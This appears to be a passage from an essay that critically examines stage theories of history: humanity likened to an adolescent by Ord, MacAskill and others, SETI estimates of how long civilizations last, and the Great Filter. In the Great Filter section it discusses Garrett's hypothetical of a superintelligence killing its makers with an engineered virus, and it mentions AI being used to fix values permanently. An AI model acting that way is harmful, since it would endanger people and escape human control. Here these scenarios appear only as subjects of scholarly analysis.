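The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made the best-known recent case against stage theories in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argue that people have always experimented with ways of living together, and that there was no single path from small equal bands through farming to cities and kings. Some peoples changed their political system with the seasons, living under strong leaders for only part of the year. In the Middle East, some three thousand years passed between the first cultivation of wild cereals and full dependence on farming. The builders of Stonehenge had largely given up growing cereals and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle and pigs. Around 4000 BCE, people in what is now Ukraine built settlements that may have held ten thousand inhabitants or more, with no sign of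 a palace or a ruling class.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, objected that Graeber and Wengrow were too quick to treat a lack of evidence for rulers as evidence that there were none. Beheim found the same mistake in the *Nature* paper. Rulers don't always build palaces, and some of the archaeologists who excavated the Ukrainian sites think few people lived there all year round. The ancient historian Walter Scheidel accepted that early societies varied greatly, but thought the book paid too little attention to what happened over the long run. Farming spread across most of the habitable world, states followed in many places where it took hold, and peoples who chose to live otherwise had less and less room to do so.

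Both sides can be largely right. One people that gave up its crops refutes the claim that no society goes back on farming, and the British evidence is better for this than the Ukrainian because it doesn't depend on anything being missing. But such exceptions weaken much less the claim that farming made states far more likely over several thousand years. Scheidel describes a long-run trend with causes we partly understand, such as how easily a ruler can tax stored grain. That trend can hold even if societies didn't all go through the same stages, and Graeber and Wengrow give good reason to think they didn't.

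### A test for stage claims

Before accepting that a society is in a certain stage, or that another stage comes next, we can ask whoever makes the claim to do three things:

- Name the markers of each stage before looking at the cases.
- Say what would count as a skipped stage.
- State what the claim forbids, meaning something that could happen and would show it to be false.

The anthropologist Elman Service's 1962 division of societies into bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states lacks reliable markers. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* notes that nobody has found criteria that reliably distinguish each category from all the others, although many researchers still find the scheme useful. A defender of the sequence can therefore protect it by moving a difficult case from one category to the next. Rostow's theory meets all three requirements, so his claim about British investment could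 be tested and shown to be wrong.

Suppose someone claims that every society adopts writing before its population passes a million. A society that passed a million without writing would be a counterexample. The Inca empire had perhaps ten million people when the Spanish arrived in the 1530s, and it had no writing in the ordinary sense. Its officials kept censuses and tax records on knotted cords called khipus.

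The claim's defender might answer that khipus are a kind of writing. That could be reasonable, since scholars still disagree about whether some of them recorded language as well as numbers. But someone who adopts this view only after hearing about the Incas has to apply it everywhere. If knots that record numbers count as writing, then notched tally sticks probably do too, and people used those long before there were cities.

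## Humanity described as an adolescent

Humanity has no others of its kind for comparison, so many writers have compared it to a growing person, but they have disagreed about the person's age.

### One long life

In the late 380s the Christian theologian Augustine divided history into six ages and matched each to a stage of life. Infancy lasted from Adam to Noah, childhood from Noah to Abraham, and adolescence from Abraham to King David. Augustine thus placed the end of humanity's adolescence some 1,400 years before his own time, and thought he was living in the world's old age, which had begun with Christ.

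Around 1647 the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that physicists shouldn't defer to ancient authors. He suggested thinking of all the generations as one man who lives forever and never stops learning. The Greeks and Romans lived in this man's childhood, so anyone looking for the wisdom of age should look to the present. In 1688 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle wrote that the man had excelled at poetry and eloquence in his youth and reasoned better now, in his prime. Fontenelle said he would never decline into old age.

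Fontenelle's comparison of humanity to a man can't have been his reason for expecting knowledge to keep growing, because he already expected it and kept only the parts of a human life that fitted. Nisbet criticized people who take such comparisons literally, which Fontenelle did not do. Pascal's argument depends only on the fact that people inherit what earlier people learned, which is true whether or not humanity resembles a man.

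### Hall's adolescents

Stevens (2004) credits the American psychologist G. Stanley Hall with first using "adolescence" for a specific period of human growth. Augustine had already used the Latin word for a time of life, but Hall's two-volume *Adolescence* (1904) did much to make the teenage years a subject of scientific study. Hall described them as a time of "storm and stress", a phrase he took from a German literary movement.

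Hall explained the storms of adolescence by recapitulation, the theory that each child repeats the history of the species while growing up. In *Youth*, a shorter version of his *Adolescence* for parents and teachers, he treated the years from eight to twelve as a repeat of primitive human development. The uneven growth that follows reminded him of "some ancient period of storm and stress" in which our ancestors had broken with their old ways and reached a higher level. Hall therefore placed humanity's stormy period far in the past and saw modern teenagers as reliving it.

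G. Stanley Hall thought it counterproductive to push children beyond their stage of development, according to New World Encyclopedia's *G. Stanley Hall*. He took the same view of colonized peoples, whom he called adolescents of adult size. He wanted colonial powers to treat them more gently, and he was the first president of the American Congo Reform Association, which campaigned against atrocities in King Leopold's Congo. But he still assumed that colonized peoples needed guardians. The magazine Electra describes how Hall also told Americans that their country was young, and that believing this would make "the faith in our future curative". In their case he treated youth as a reason for confidence, not for the supervision he thought Africans needed.

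Biologists later abandoned recapitulation. Embryos of related species do resemble one another, but they don't pass through the adult forms of their ancestors. Hall's version also required children to inherit memories and habits that their ancestors had acquired. In *G. Stanley Hall's adolescence*, the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett finds surprisingly many similarities between Hall's views of teenagers and those of psychologists today, but today's psychologists don't share his theory of inheritance. Without that theory, we can't infer anything about the species from facts about teenagers unless someone can show that similar causes are at work in both.

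### How stormy adolescence is

The anthropologist Margaret Mead went to Samoa in 1925 to find out whether adolescence has to be stormy. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928) she reported that girls there mostly grew up calmly, with relaxed attitudes to sex and plenty of relatives to go to if they quarrelled with their parents. If she was right, turmoil is not a biological necessity. The anthropologist Derek Freeman argued in 1983 that Samoans were strict about virginity and that their teenagers got into a lot of trouble. He later claimed that two of Mead's companions had fooled her with jokes about their love lives. Much of Freeman's evidence came from other islands and later decades, and the anthropologist Paul Shankman has shown that the evidence for the hoax is weak, though Mead probably did make Samoan adolescence sound easier than it was.

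Psychologists no longer need evidence from Samoa to judge whether adolescence is generally turbulent. In 1999 Arnett reviewed research on three kinds of "storm and stress": conflict with parents, mood swings and risky behaviour. He concluded that all three are more likely in adolescence than at other ages, but that many teenagers experience little of them and that their prevalence varies between cultures.

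The popular explanation of teenage recklessness is that the brain is unfinished. The magazine Nautilus attributes most of adolescent turbulence to the frontal cortex, which handles planning and impulse control and isn't fully wired until the mid-twenties. Psychologists' "dual-systems" model adds that the brain's response to rewards becomes stronger around puberty, years before self-control matures. In a 2005 experiment by Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg, people played a driving game in which they decided how far to go after a traffic light turned yellow. Teenagers took about twice as many risks with friends watching as they did alone, while adults over 24 took no more. Courts have taken an interest in this kind of research. CLBB's *White Paper on the Science of Late Adolescence* (2024), which deals with young people's legal responsibility, covers peer influence and the difference between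 "cold" decisions, made calmly, and "hot" ones, made under emotion.

Critics of the model think it attributes too much to brain development. In a 2015 analysis, Ivy Defoe and colleagues pooled many laboratory studies and found that adolescents took more risks than adults but about as many as children. If a surge at puberty were the main cause, children should have taken fewer risks than adolescents. Teenagers may look more reckless than children in daily life partly because children can't get cars or alcohol. The psychologist Daniel Romer and others argue that much teenage risk-taking is exploration by people who lack experience.

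### How Toby Ord gets sixteen

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has done the most to revive the comparison. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old and writes that it is "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and Ord takes ours to be 200,000 years old. That is a fifth of the typical span, and a fifth of an eighty-year life is sixteen years.

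The answer depends heavily on the figures used. Fossils from Morocco suggest that our species is closer to 300,000 years old. Ord mentions that our relative *Homo erectus* survived for almost two million years, and that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion. We could also count lives instead of years. About 118 billion people have been born, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, estimates that 80 trillion more will be if humanity lasts a million years at its present population.

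| Humanity so far | Humanity's whole life | Age on an 80-year scale |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 million years | 16 years |
| 300,000 years | 1 million years | 24 years |
| 200,000 years | 2 million years | 8 years |
| 200,000 years | 1 billion years | about 6 days |
| 118 billion births | about 80 trillion births | about 6 weeks |

An age of 24 could arguably still count as adolescence, since the textbook chapter *Growing and Developing* recommends considering adolescence together with the years up to the middle or late twenties, but an age of six days could not. In his introduction, Ord considers a future of trillions of years and places humanity in its "earliest infancy", eighteen pages before he describes it as sixteen. If these ages were measurements, the appropriate advice would be very different for each, since a warning about fast driving is useful to a sixteen-year-old but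 not to a newborn.

Even if we agreed on a figure, we would learn little about maturity from it, because the share of its life an animal has lived doesn't show how developed it is. A mayfly may spend a year or more underwater as a wingless nymph and then a day or so as an adult, so it is still immature when its life is nearly over. Likewise, a sixteen-year-old is adolescent because of the changes in her body, not the fraction of her life she has lived.

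Species may not age in this way. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen studied the fossil records of many groups of organisms and found that a group's chance of dying out hardly depended on how long it had existed. Later researchers have found exceptions, but where his finding holds, a species that has lasted 200,000 years has as long an expected future as a new one, so it makes no sense to call it a fifth of the way through its life.

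Ord's calculation that humanity is an adolescent begins with an "if", and he immediately adds that humanity is not a typical species. His argument that the present is dangerous rests on nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI, and would be just as strong if the calculation had given a different age.

### What we know about a teenager's future

Parents can reasonably expect a wild sixteen-year-old to calm down, partly because growing up follows an inherited programme. Puberty begins when part of the brain starts releasing a hormone in pulses, and the changes that follow don't depend on the teenager making wise decisions. No known similar programme takes a species from inventing nuclear weapons to controlling them safely. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but only because scientists had found the damage and diplomats had negotiated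 a treaty, and the negotiations could have failed.

Parents can also rely on billions of earlier cases. About 99% of American fifteen-year-olds live to be 25, and insurers know a good deal about which ones are likely to crash a car. Humanity's closest equivalents to earlier cases are other human species, such as *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, which are all extinct and never had the power to destroy themselves.

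A teenager also has adults who care for her, set limits, pay for what she breaks and decide when she can use the car. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020), Ord describes how adults grant these freedoms gradually, and concedes that humanity has no "caring guardian". He concludes that we "will have to grow up fast". We may well need to, but that is no reason to think that we will. One part of humanity also can't simply take over as guardian of the rest, which is what the League of Nations mandates tried to arrange.

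Caring adults also make sure that teenagers can survive most of their mistakes. If Romer is right about inexperience, learning from those mistakes is a large part of how people grow up. Someone who skids on a wet road and gets home safely, for example, drives more slowly next time. Humanity can also learn from near misses and smaller disasters, but as Ord points out in *The Precipice*, it would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe, so it has to rely on foresight rather than trial and error to avoid one.

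The comparison can also suggest the wrong remedy. Ord admits that humanity "is not a coherent agent", but replies that we still talk about the interests of companies and countries, which aren't coherent agents either. However, nobody can sign a contract that binds humanity, as directors can for a company.

In Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, both Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to avoid a nuclear war in October 1962, but a Soviet general in Cuba shot down an American plane against Khrushchev's orders. An American warship then dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, who was out of radio contact and thought that war might have begun, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. He was stopped only because the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent. The captain was acting in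 anger, and more self-control would have helped, but much of the danger came from people who couldn't talk to one another or control their own forces. Better communications and a rule requiring several officers to consent to a launch would reduce that danger even if everyone stayed just as hot-tempered.

### MacAskill's imprudent teenager

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares humanity to an imprudent teenager who takes dangerous risks with most of her life ahead of her. Charter quotes his description of her as one who "speeds round blind corners, drunk, without wearing a seat belt". MacAskill took risks himself as a teenager in Glasgow, where he used to climb buildings and once narrowly escaped serious injury when he put his foot through a skylight. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because a teenager knows roughly how long she can expect to live. Humanity is more like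 a teenager who might die within months or live for a thousand years.

The book opens by asking readers to imagine living through every human life in order, from the first to the last. Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, calls this "only an allegory, not an argument", and says that it shades into the metaphor of the teenager. He objects that it turns what we owe to other people into something we owe to ourselves. A teenager who stays in to study on a Saturday gets the benefit herself a few years later. People who pay higher taxes now to prevent a plague in 2200 will be dead by then. They may still have a duty to pay, but it is a duty to others. Unlike someone planning her own life, we therefore have to ask how much it is fair to demand and from whom.

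MacAskill also argues for the duty without using the allegory. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and a child cuts herself on it, the injury is equally bad whether it happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. This supports caring about future people whether or not humanity can be treated as a single person.

Wolfendale also objects to what MacAskill seems to mean by growing up. He argues that ethics may make the same demands of each of us and require us to cooperate, but it shouldn't compel us to act as one. In his view, MacAskill's teenager matures by choosing the best career and settling down to it. MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a safe period in which people would work out what the best society is like. Wolfendale compares this to a gap year, after which humanity would fix its values for good. He prefers Kant's idea of enlightenment, in which every generation can reopen the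 question of how to live.

This is somewhat unfair to MacAskill, who worries a great deal about societies fixing their values too early and wants them to keep experimenting. But Wolfendale is right to be suspicious of the word "mature". In a BBC essay excerpted in Hot Air's *What is longtermism and why does it matter?* (2022), MacAskill says that to mature as a species we need to embrace longtermism, which he defines as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. By that standard, anyone who has considered longtermism carefully and rejected it is holding up humanity's development. Philosophers disagree about longtermism over questions that have nothing to do with immaturity, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people.

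### Whether civilizations harden with age

MacAskill thinks that choices made early in a civilization's history can shape its future, much as choices made in youth can shape the rest of a life. He compares civilization to molten glass. As Prospect explains it, civilization is in its early days and we can still decide its eventual shape. MacAskill sees a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" in history. One of his examples is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed for influence. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, Chinese philosophical culture had become much harder to change. He believes that the whole world is now in a similarly open period, and that AI could end it.

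In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill never gives a measure of plasticity or much evidence that our time has a lot of it. Elsewhere in the book, MacAskill describes the modern world as homogeneous, with a single global culture, which suggests that plasticity is low. Schliesser also notes that the age of the Hundred Schools is also called the Warring States period. Many doctrines could flourish then because no empire was strong enough to impose one. He thinks that anyone who wants to keep values diverse should therefore study the institutions that prevent empire, and that MacAskill hardly considers them.

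Later Chinese history supports Schliesser. Glass hardens by itself as it cools, but Chinese thought narrowed after Qin conquered its rival states in 221 BCE and later emperors promoted Confucianism and made it the route to office. Buddhism, which arrived from India under the Han dynasty, profoundly changed Chinese philosophy over the following centuries, so Chinese thought did not simply grow more rigid with time.

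MacAskill has a separate reason to expect AI to make values harder to change. Writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years, and he thinks AI could preserve them for millions, since an AI system need not die or change its goals. Schliesser answers that writing also greatly increased the variety of ideas. He adds that an argument MacAskill relies on starts from a utopian premise, that most of the world's great powers agree to set up an institution to pursue a fixed agenda. That is a good objection to the argument, but values could also become fixed without such an agreement. Schliesser himself observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values came from conquest, and a government with far better AI than its rivals might not need their consent. The danger could therefore be real, but it would depend on who controls the technology, not on civilization's age.

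### What the comparison gets right

The comparison helps explain why extinction would be worse if humanity could have a long future. If a sixteen-year-old and a seventy-nine-year-old each take a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the sixteen-year-old risks far more years of life. Similarly, extinction would be a much greater loss if humanity could otherwise last for a million years than if an asteroid were certain to destroy it next century. This holds as long as future lives matter, whether or not humanity is in any particular stage.

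Ord also uses the comparison to an adolescent to illustrate political short-sightedness. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (Ord, 2020), he says that a four-year election cycle is like four hours in the adolescent's life (closer to three on his own scale), so leaders who look three elections ahead are planning for less than a day. He thinks humanity needs "civilizational virtues" such as patience and prudence.

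The comparison mainly conveys that power can grow faster than the ability to handle it, a condition Carl Sagan called "technological adolescence". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* sums up Amodei's essay with a similar image of a teenager who has just got the keys to a supercar. Evidence for this gap doesn't depend on the comparison. The Irish Times' review of Ord's *The Precipice* repeats his point that the international convention against biological weapons had only four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. The convention also has no inspectors, though governments could agree to create some and let them visit laboratories, regardless of how mature humanity is.

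## Stages of civilization on other planets

In the early 1960s, astronomers began to describe a common path of development for civilizations on other planets, much as Morgan had for peoples. They were starting the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), mostly by listening for radio signals. To decide how many stars to listen to, they had to guess how often civilizations arise and how long they last. *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (Kaplan, 1971), a Soviet survey of the subject, called this kind of study "exosociology" and began with the theory of how civilizations develop.

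The main reason for expecting civilizations on other planets to follow a common path was the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that Earth is probably typical. Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, uses it to infer that other planets go through a similar sequence: life, complex life, intelligence, culture and technology, and finally membership of a galactic community. Turgot had read travellers' reports about hunters and herders, but astronomers have no reports about any other inhabited planet. Earth has also not reached the last stage in Lemarchand's sequence.

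### How long technical civilizations last

In a 1961 paper in *Science*, the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner estimated a probability and a typical lifetime for each way a technical civilization could end. He thought two motives had driven technology on Earth, the struggle for domination and the wish for an easy life. The first would tend to destroy a civilization and the second to make it degenerate.

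| How the civilization ends | Typical lifetime | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It destroys all life on the planet | 100 years | 5% |
| It destroys only higher life | 30 years | 60% |
| Its members degenerate physically or mentally | 30,000 years | 15% |
| It loses interest in science and technology | 10,000 years | 20% |

Multiplying each lifetime by its probability and adding the results gives an average of about 6,500 years. The lifetimes and probabilities were guesses, because nobody had observed any of these endings. The average is also far from typical, since 65 per cent of civilizations are assumed to destroy themselves within about a century and the rest account for nearly all of it. Long-lived civilizations are more likely to exist at any given moment, so von Hoerner expected one that we contacted to be about 12,000 years old, even if most civilizations died young.

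In the same year the American astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy whose signals we might detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

In Drake's equation, R is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology appears. Multiplied together, these six terms give the number of new communicating civilizations a year. Multiplying that by L, the average lifetime of such a civilization, gives the number that exist at one time. In the same way, if two cafés open in a town every year and each lasts five years, the town will have about ten.

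The equation makes weaker claims than a stage theory. It treats life as a prerequisite for intelligence, and intelligence for technology, but it allows most planets to stop at any point. Anyone who chooses a value for L makes a claim about stages, because the choice requires a view of what happens to civilizations after they invent radio.

In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, Sagan (1963) showed how much depends on this choice. He estimated that ten stars form each year, that each has about one planet suitable for life, and that life nearly always begins there. He gave intelligence and technology a one in ten chance each, so a new civilization appears every ten years and N is a tenth of L. The galaxy would then contain fewer than ten civilizations if they destroyed themselves within a century of learning to communicate, but more than ten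 million if they learned to live with themselves and lasted more than a hundred million years. Sagan guessed that at least a few per cent survive, and settled on a million civilizations.

He thought that a civilization that survived its first century was unlikely to destroy itself later. He had no evidence for this, and admitted that for L there was "not even one known terrestrial example", because our own civilization hadn't ended.

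Other early estimates varied widely. *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) reports that Drake himself guessed 10,000 civilizations lasting 10,000 years each, and notes that much of the early speculation took place under the threat of nuclear war. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) reports that some of SETI's first supporters thought up to 99 per cent of civilizations would destroy themselves before making contact. Iosif Shklovskii, who wrote a textbook on the subject with Sagan, eventually gave up on SETI for this reason. These astronomers had good reason to fear a nuclear war on Earth, but their fear was not evidence that civilizations on other planets destroy themselves.

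The meaning of L has also changed. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) describes how writers moved from the lifetime of a civilization to the time during which it sends out detectable signals. Earth is becoming a weaker radio source as people change how they communicate, so a long-lived civilization could have a short L. A single lifetime may also be the wrong measure. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates a thousand years in which civilizations can collapse to an earlier stage and recover several times, and replaces the lifetime with the share of that time in which a civilization is active.

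### Kardashev's types

In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by energy use to work out how strong a signal each could send. A type I civilization uses about as much power as humanity did then, roughly 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, and type III that of its galaxy. Kardashev calculated that if humanity's energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 3,200 years.

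Within a decade type I had moved. Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, described it as using all the energy sources available on a planet, and thought humanity would get there in a few decades. The same year Sagan, in *The Cosmic Connection*, devoted a chapter to classifying civilizations. He filled the gaps between the types with a formula, in which P is the power a civilization uses in watts:

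K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73. Doubling P adds 0.3 to the logarithm and therefore 0.03 to K. Type I begins at 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times what humanity uses now. Reaching it would take a little over 600 years at Kardashev's 1 per cent annual growth.

| Power in watts | K | Example |
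|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 | Humanity in 1964, Kardashev's type I |
| 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | Humanity now |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | Sagan's type I |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | All the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | The Sun's whole output |

People often say that humanity has not yet reached type I. That is true on Sagan's definition and false on Kardashev's.

K measures only energy use. Two planets that each use 2 × 10¹³ watts both score 0.73, even if one has thousands of nuclear missiles and the other has none. A society that insulates its houses and burns less gas moves down the scale. Sagan added a letter for the amount of information a civilization has stored, and gave humanity an H, but neither measure covers how carefully a civilization uses what it has. Like the World Bank's income groups, the types are points on a scale rather than stages of development.

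Companies have nevertheless adopted the types as goals. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres for AI. In its application, the company described them as a first step towards a type II civilization. If each satellite ran on 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use 10¹¹ watts, which would raise humanity's power use by half a per cent and K by about 0.0002. Even a much larger rise in K would not be evidence of whether people could control the AI running on those satellites.

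### Sagan's technological adolescence

The phrase "technological adolescence" dates from 1979 at the latest, when Sagan used it for the dangerous period that humanity was passing through. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine *Cosmic Search*, he argued that any message we received would probably come from a civilization far ahead of ours, since one even slightly behind us would have no radio telescopes. We would therefore know from receiving the message, even before anyone decoded it, that a civilization can survive such a period. Sagan hoped the message might also contain instructions for getting "through adolescence to maturity".

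A message would show that survival is possible, but not that it is common. If a thousand civilizations had died for each one that survived, we would hear only from the survivor. The senders might also never have had a dangerous adolescence. Sagan suggested in 1963 that some planets might settle their national conflicts and set up a planetary government before anyone there invented weapons of mass destruction. We could learn little about our own chances from their survival, because we invented the weapons before reaching that kind of political unity.

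In Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), a message arrives from the star Vega, 26 light-years away. A passage that Quotewise reproduces describes whole populations taking it as a reason for hope, and some people concluding that technological civilizations "did not inevitably self-destruct". That is as much as they could properly conclude. In the 1997 film, the astronomer Ellie Arroway says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence, and Amodei begins his essay with this scene. (Sagan later called the same dangerous period the "time of perils", in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994).)

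SETI writers also compared planets the way nineteenth-century scholars had compared peoples. Sagan likened humanity to isolated societies in the Amazon basin that can't detect the radio traffic around them, and wondered whether advanced civilizations had a rule against interfering with "backward or emerging" ones. In *von Hoerner on SETI*, an interview with Gearhart, von Hoerner said we would learn from older civilizations "just as children learn from adults". He thought contact would end our culture, as it had ended the cultures of Stone Age peoples, and hoped the aliens would handle contact better than we had.

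These writers ranked their own society near the bottom, which makes their ranking much less self-serving than Morgan's. But they still assumed a single sequence of stages. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem doubted this in the *Votum separatum* section of his *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He thought the universe might contain countless kinds of intelligence moving along "different trajectories", each busy with its own planet. On his view, humanity might hear nothing even in a crowded galaxy.

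### The Great Filter

In a 1998 essay, the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilization that spreads visibly through space, including the origin of life, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals with big brains. Nobody has seen a civilization that has completed all nine, although one could have begun on a great many planets. Hanson concluded that at least one step must be extremely hard, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter.

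If the hard step is an early one, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilization at our level fails to get much further. Finding simple life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that life begins easily and make it more likely that the hard step is still to come.

A filter that lies ahead would have to stop almost every civilization. Von Hoerner estimated in his interview with Gearhart that the galaxy has about a billion habitable planets, and that a wave of colonization could have started from any of them about four billion years ago. He thought that civilizations might have to stagnate to survive, but he couldn't see why that should be true without "an exception or two in a billion of cases". The view that all civilizations destroy themselves has the same problem.

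The silence from other civilizations may need no explanation. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the full range of scientific uncertainty for each term of the Drake equation instead of a single best guess. They found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, mainly because nobody knows how likely life is to begin. If we are alone, the silence is no reason to expect a disaster ahead.

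### Garrett on AI

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes that AI is the filter. He assumes that other civilizations arise and that all of them develop AI early on and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than its makers. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence might release an engineered virus. A civilization spread over several planets could survive the loss of one, but AI is advancing much faster than space travel. Garrett concludes that technical civilizations typically last 100 to 200 years.

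He then puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. He assumes that the three astronomical terms multiply to 0.1, and that the terms for life, intelligence and technology also multiply to 0.1. The number of communicating civilizations, N, is therefore a hundredth of L in years. The galaxy would contain one or two of them at a time, which is consistent with our not having detected any signals.

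Many other combinations are consistent with it. Garrett himself says that biologists suggest far lower values for the second group of terms. If those terms multiply to one in a million, the galaxy would contain only 0.1 civilizations on average, even if each lasted a million years. His estimate that civilizations last 100 to 200 years is based on Earth, where AI seems likely to arrive before self-sufficient colonies on other planets. He extends a fear about humanity to every civilization, so his result isn't further evidence for that fear.

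AI is also an odd candidate for the filter, because a superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus would presumably survive them. Garrett thinks machines would be especially well suited to exploring space, so we would need another explanation for why we don't see them. Other planets would also be a poor refuge from hostile software, which can travel by radio.

*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) suggests that civilizations soon move on to technologies we can't detect, which would explain why we haven't found any even if none have died out. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold, or about twenty doublings, between the point where we could first detect it from another star and the point where we no longer could. If technology doubles in capability every 100 years, a civilization stays detectable for 2,000 years. If it doubles every five years, which Garrett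 thinks is reasonable for a civilization with AI, that period falls to 100 years, and with yearly doubling it is only 20. He notes that old beacons left running, or the cost of replacing equipment, could keep a civilization detectable for longer.

The 2025 paper uses the same equation as the 2024 paper. Both set N, the number of civilizations, to a hundredth of the final term, so a value of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilizations. The 2024 paper takes that value to be how long a civilization survives, while the 2025 paper takes it to be how long we could detect one. Our failure to detect any civilizations is consistent with both interpretations, so Garrett's call for strict regulation of AI has to rest on evidence about AI.

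In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Borisenko (2026) offers a third explanation, that friendly neighbouring civilizations flash a laser at us for about a day every decade or so and we haven't looked for it properly. Borisenko calls the Kardashev scale an unreliable historical concept, but still sorts civilizations into young and mature ones. He thinks humanity could become technologically mature within a decade, meaning it would know what the laws of physics allow it to build. His evidence is that many technologies are improving more slowly than they did thirty years ago, whereas in Garrett's model humanity's technological progress is speeding up. Recent progress in AI fits Garrett's model better.

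Two popular schemes end with machines as well. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the universe. He thinks each epoch produces the next, so he claims both a fixed order and an inner cause. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes three stages. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because both their bodies and their behaviour come from evolution. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can also change their behaviour by learning. Life 3.0, which might be AI, could redesign its own body too. Each stage adds an ability to the one before, so the order comes largely from the definitions, as critics said of Piaget's stages. Tegmark doesn't claim that machines must succeed us,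 since he describes some futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence.

### Whether bad civilizations destroy themselves

Lemarchand proposes something close to a law of technological adolescence. He writes that a civilization with superior science and inferior morals is "dynamically unstable" and is guaranteed to destroy itself within the lifetime of an advanced society, which he tentatively puts at 100,000 to a million years. The idea is somewhat plausible because, as more people become able to build a terrible weapon, everyone's safety depends on more people choosing not to use one.

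But humanity is the only technical civilization anyone has observed, and its history isn't over. It has had nuclear weapons since 1945, which is less than a thousandth of the shorter period Lemarchand mentions. Even a small annual risk makes disaster nearly certain over such a long time. If the chance of destruction were one in 10,000 each year, a civilization would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000 years. The odds are the same whether the danger comes from wickedness or from faulty equipment, so a civilization's collapse wouldn't show that its morals were to blame.

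A cruel civilization that lasted would refute Lemarchand, and one is easy to imagine. A single government that had crushed all its rivals might keep dangerous weapons from everyone else for a very long time without treating anybody well. Von Hoerner thought in 1973 that survivors might need heavy regimentation, perhaps including guided breeding. He later told Gearhart that survivors would be gentle and peaceful, because the aggressive ones would have killed each other. A tyranny that had already won could still survive under that argument, though the argument might rule out civilizations whose members keep fighting.

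A surviving civilization can't tell from its own history how likely civilizations are to die out, because every survivor has a history in which it didn't. Von Hoerner supposed that new weapons upset the balance of power every seven years, with a 10 per cent chance of war each time. At that rate, war would become more likely than not after 46 years. More than fifty years have passed since he wrote this without a nuclear war, but his figures gave about a 45 per cent chance of that, so it is only weak evidence against them. Our history does provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because a limited one would have left plenty of witnesses and there hasn't been one since 1945.

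Von Hoerner wrote that a single example gives a best guess at the average but no idea how wrong that guess may be. The example may also be biased, since people can ask how common planets are only if they live on one. For the lifetime of civilizations we don't have even one completed example, and he called his own figure of 100,000 years a "free guess". *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) proposes treating species with energy-intensive technology on many planets as a population, and studying their average lifetime to learn about our prospects. This would be a good method if anyone had found such a population, but so far astronomers have only estimated how large it might be.

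One of von Hoerner's warnings was about Earth, so we can check it. He listed population growth among the crises that technical civilizations run into, and fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve, extended forwards, reached infinity in 2026. He didn't expect that to happen, but he concluded that governments would have to control births, because people who chose small families would leave fewer descendants than those who didn't. The growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, and has since fallen by more than half. China imposed limits, but birth rates also fell steeply in many countries that left the choice to parents.

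## Technological maturity as the end state

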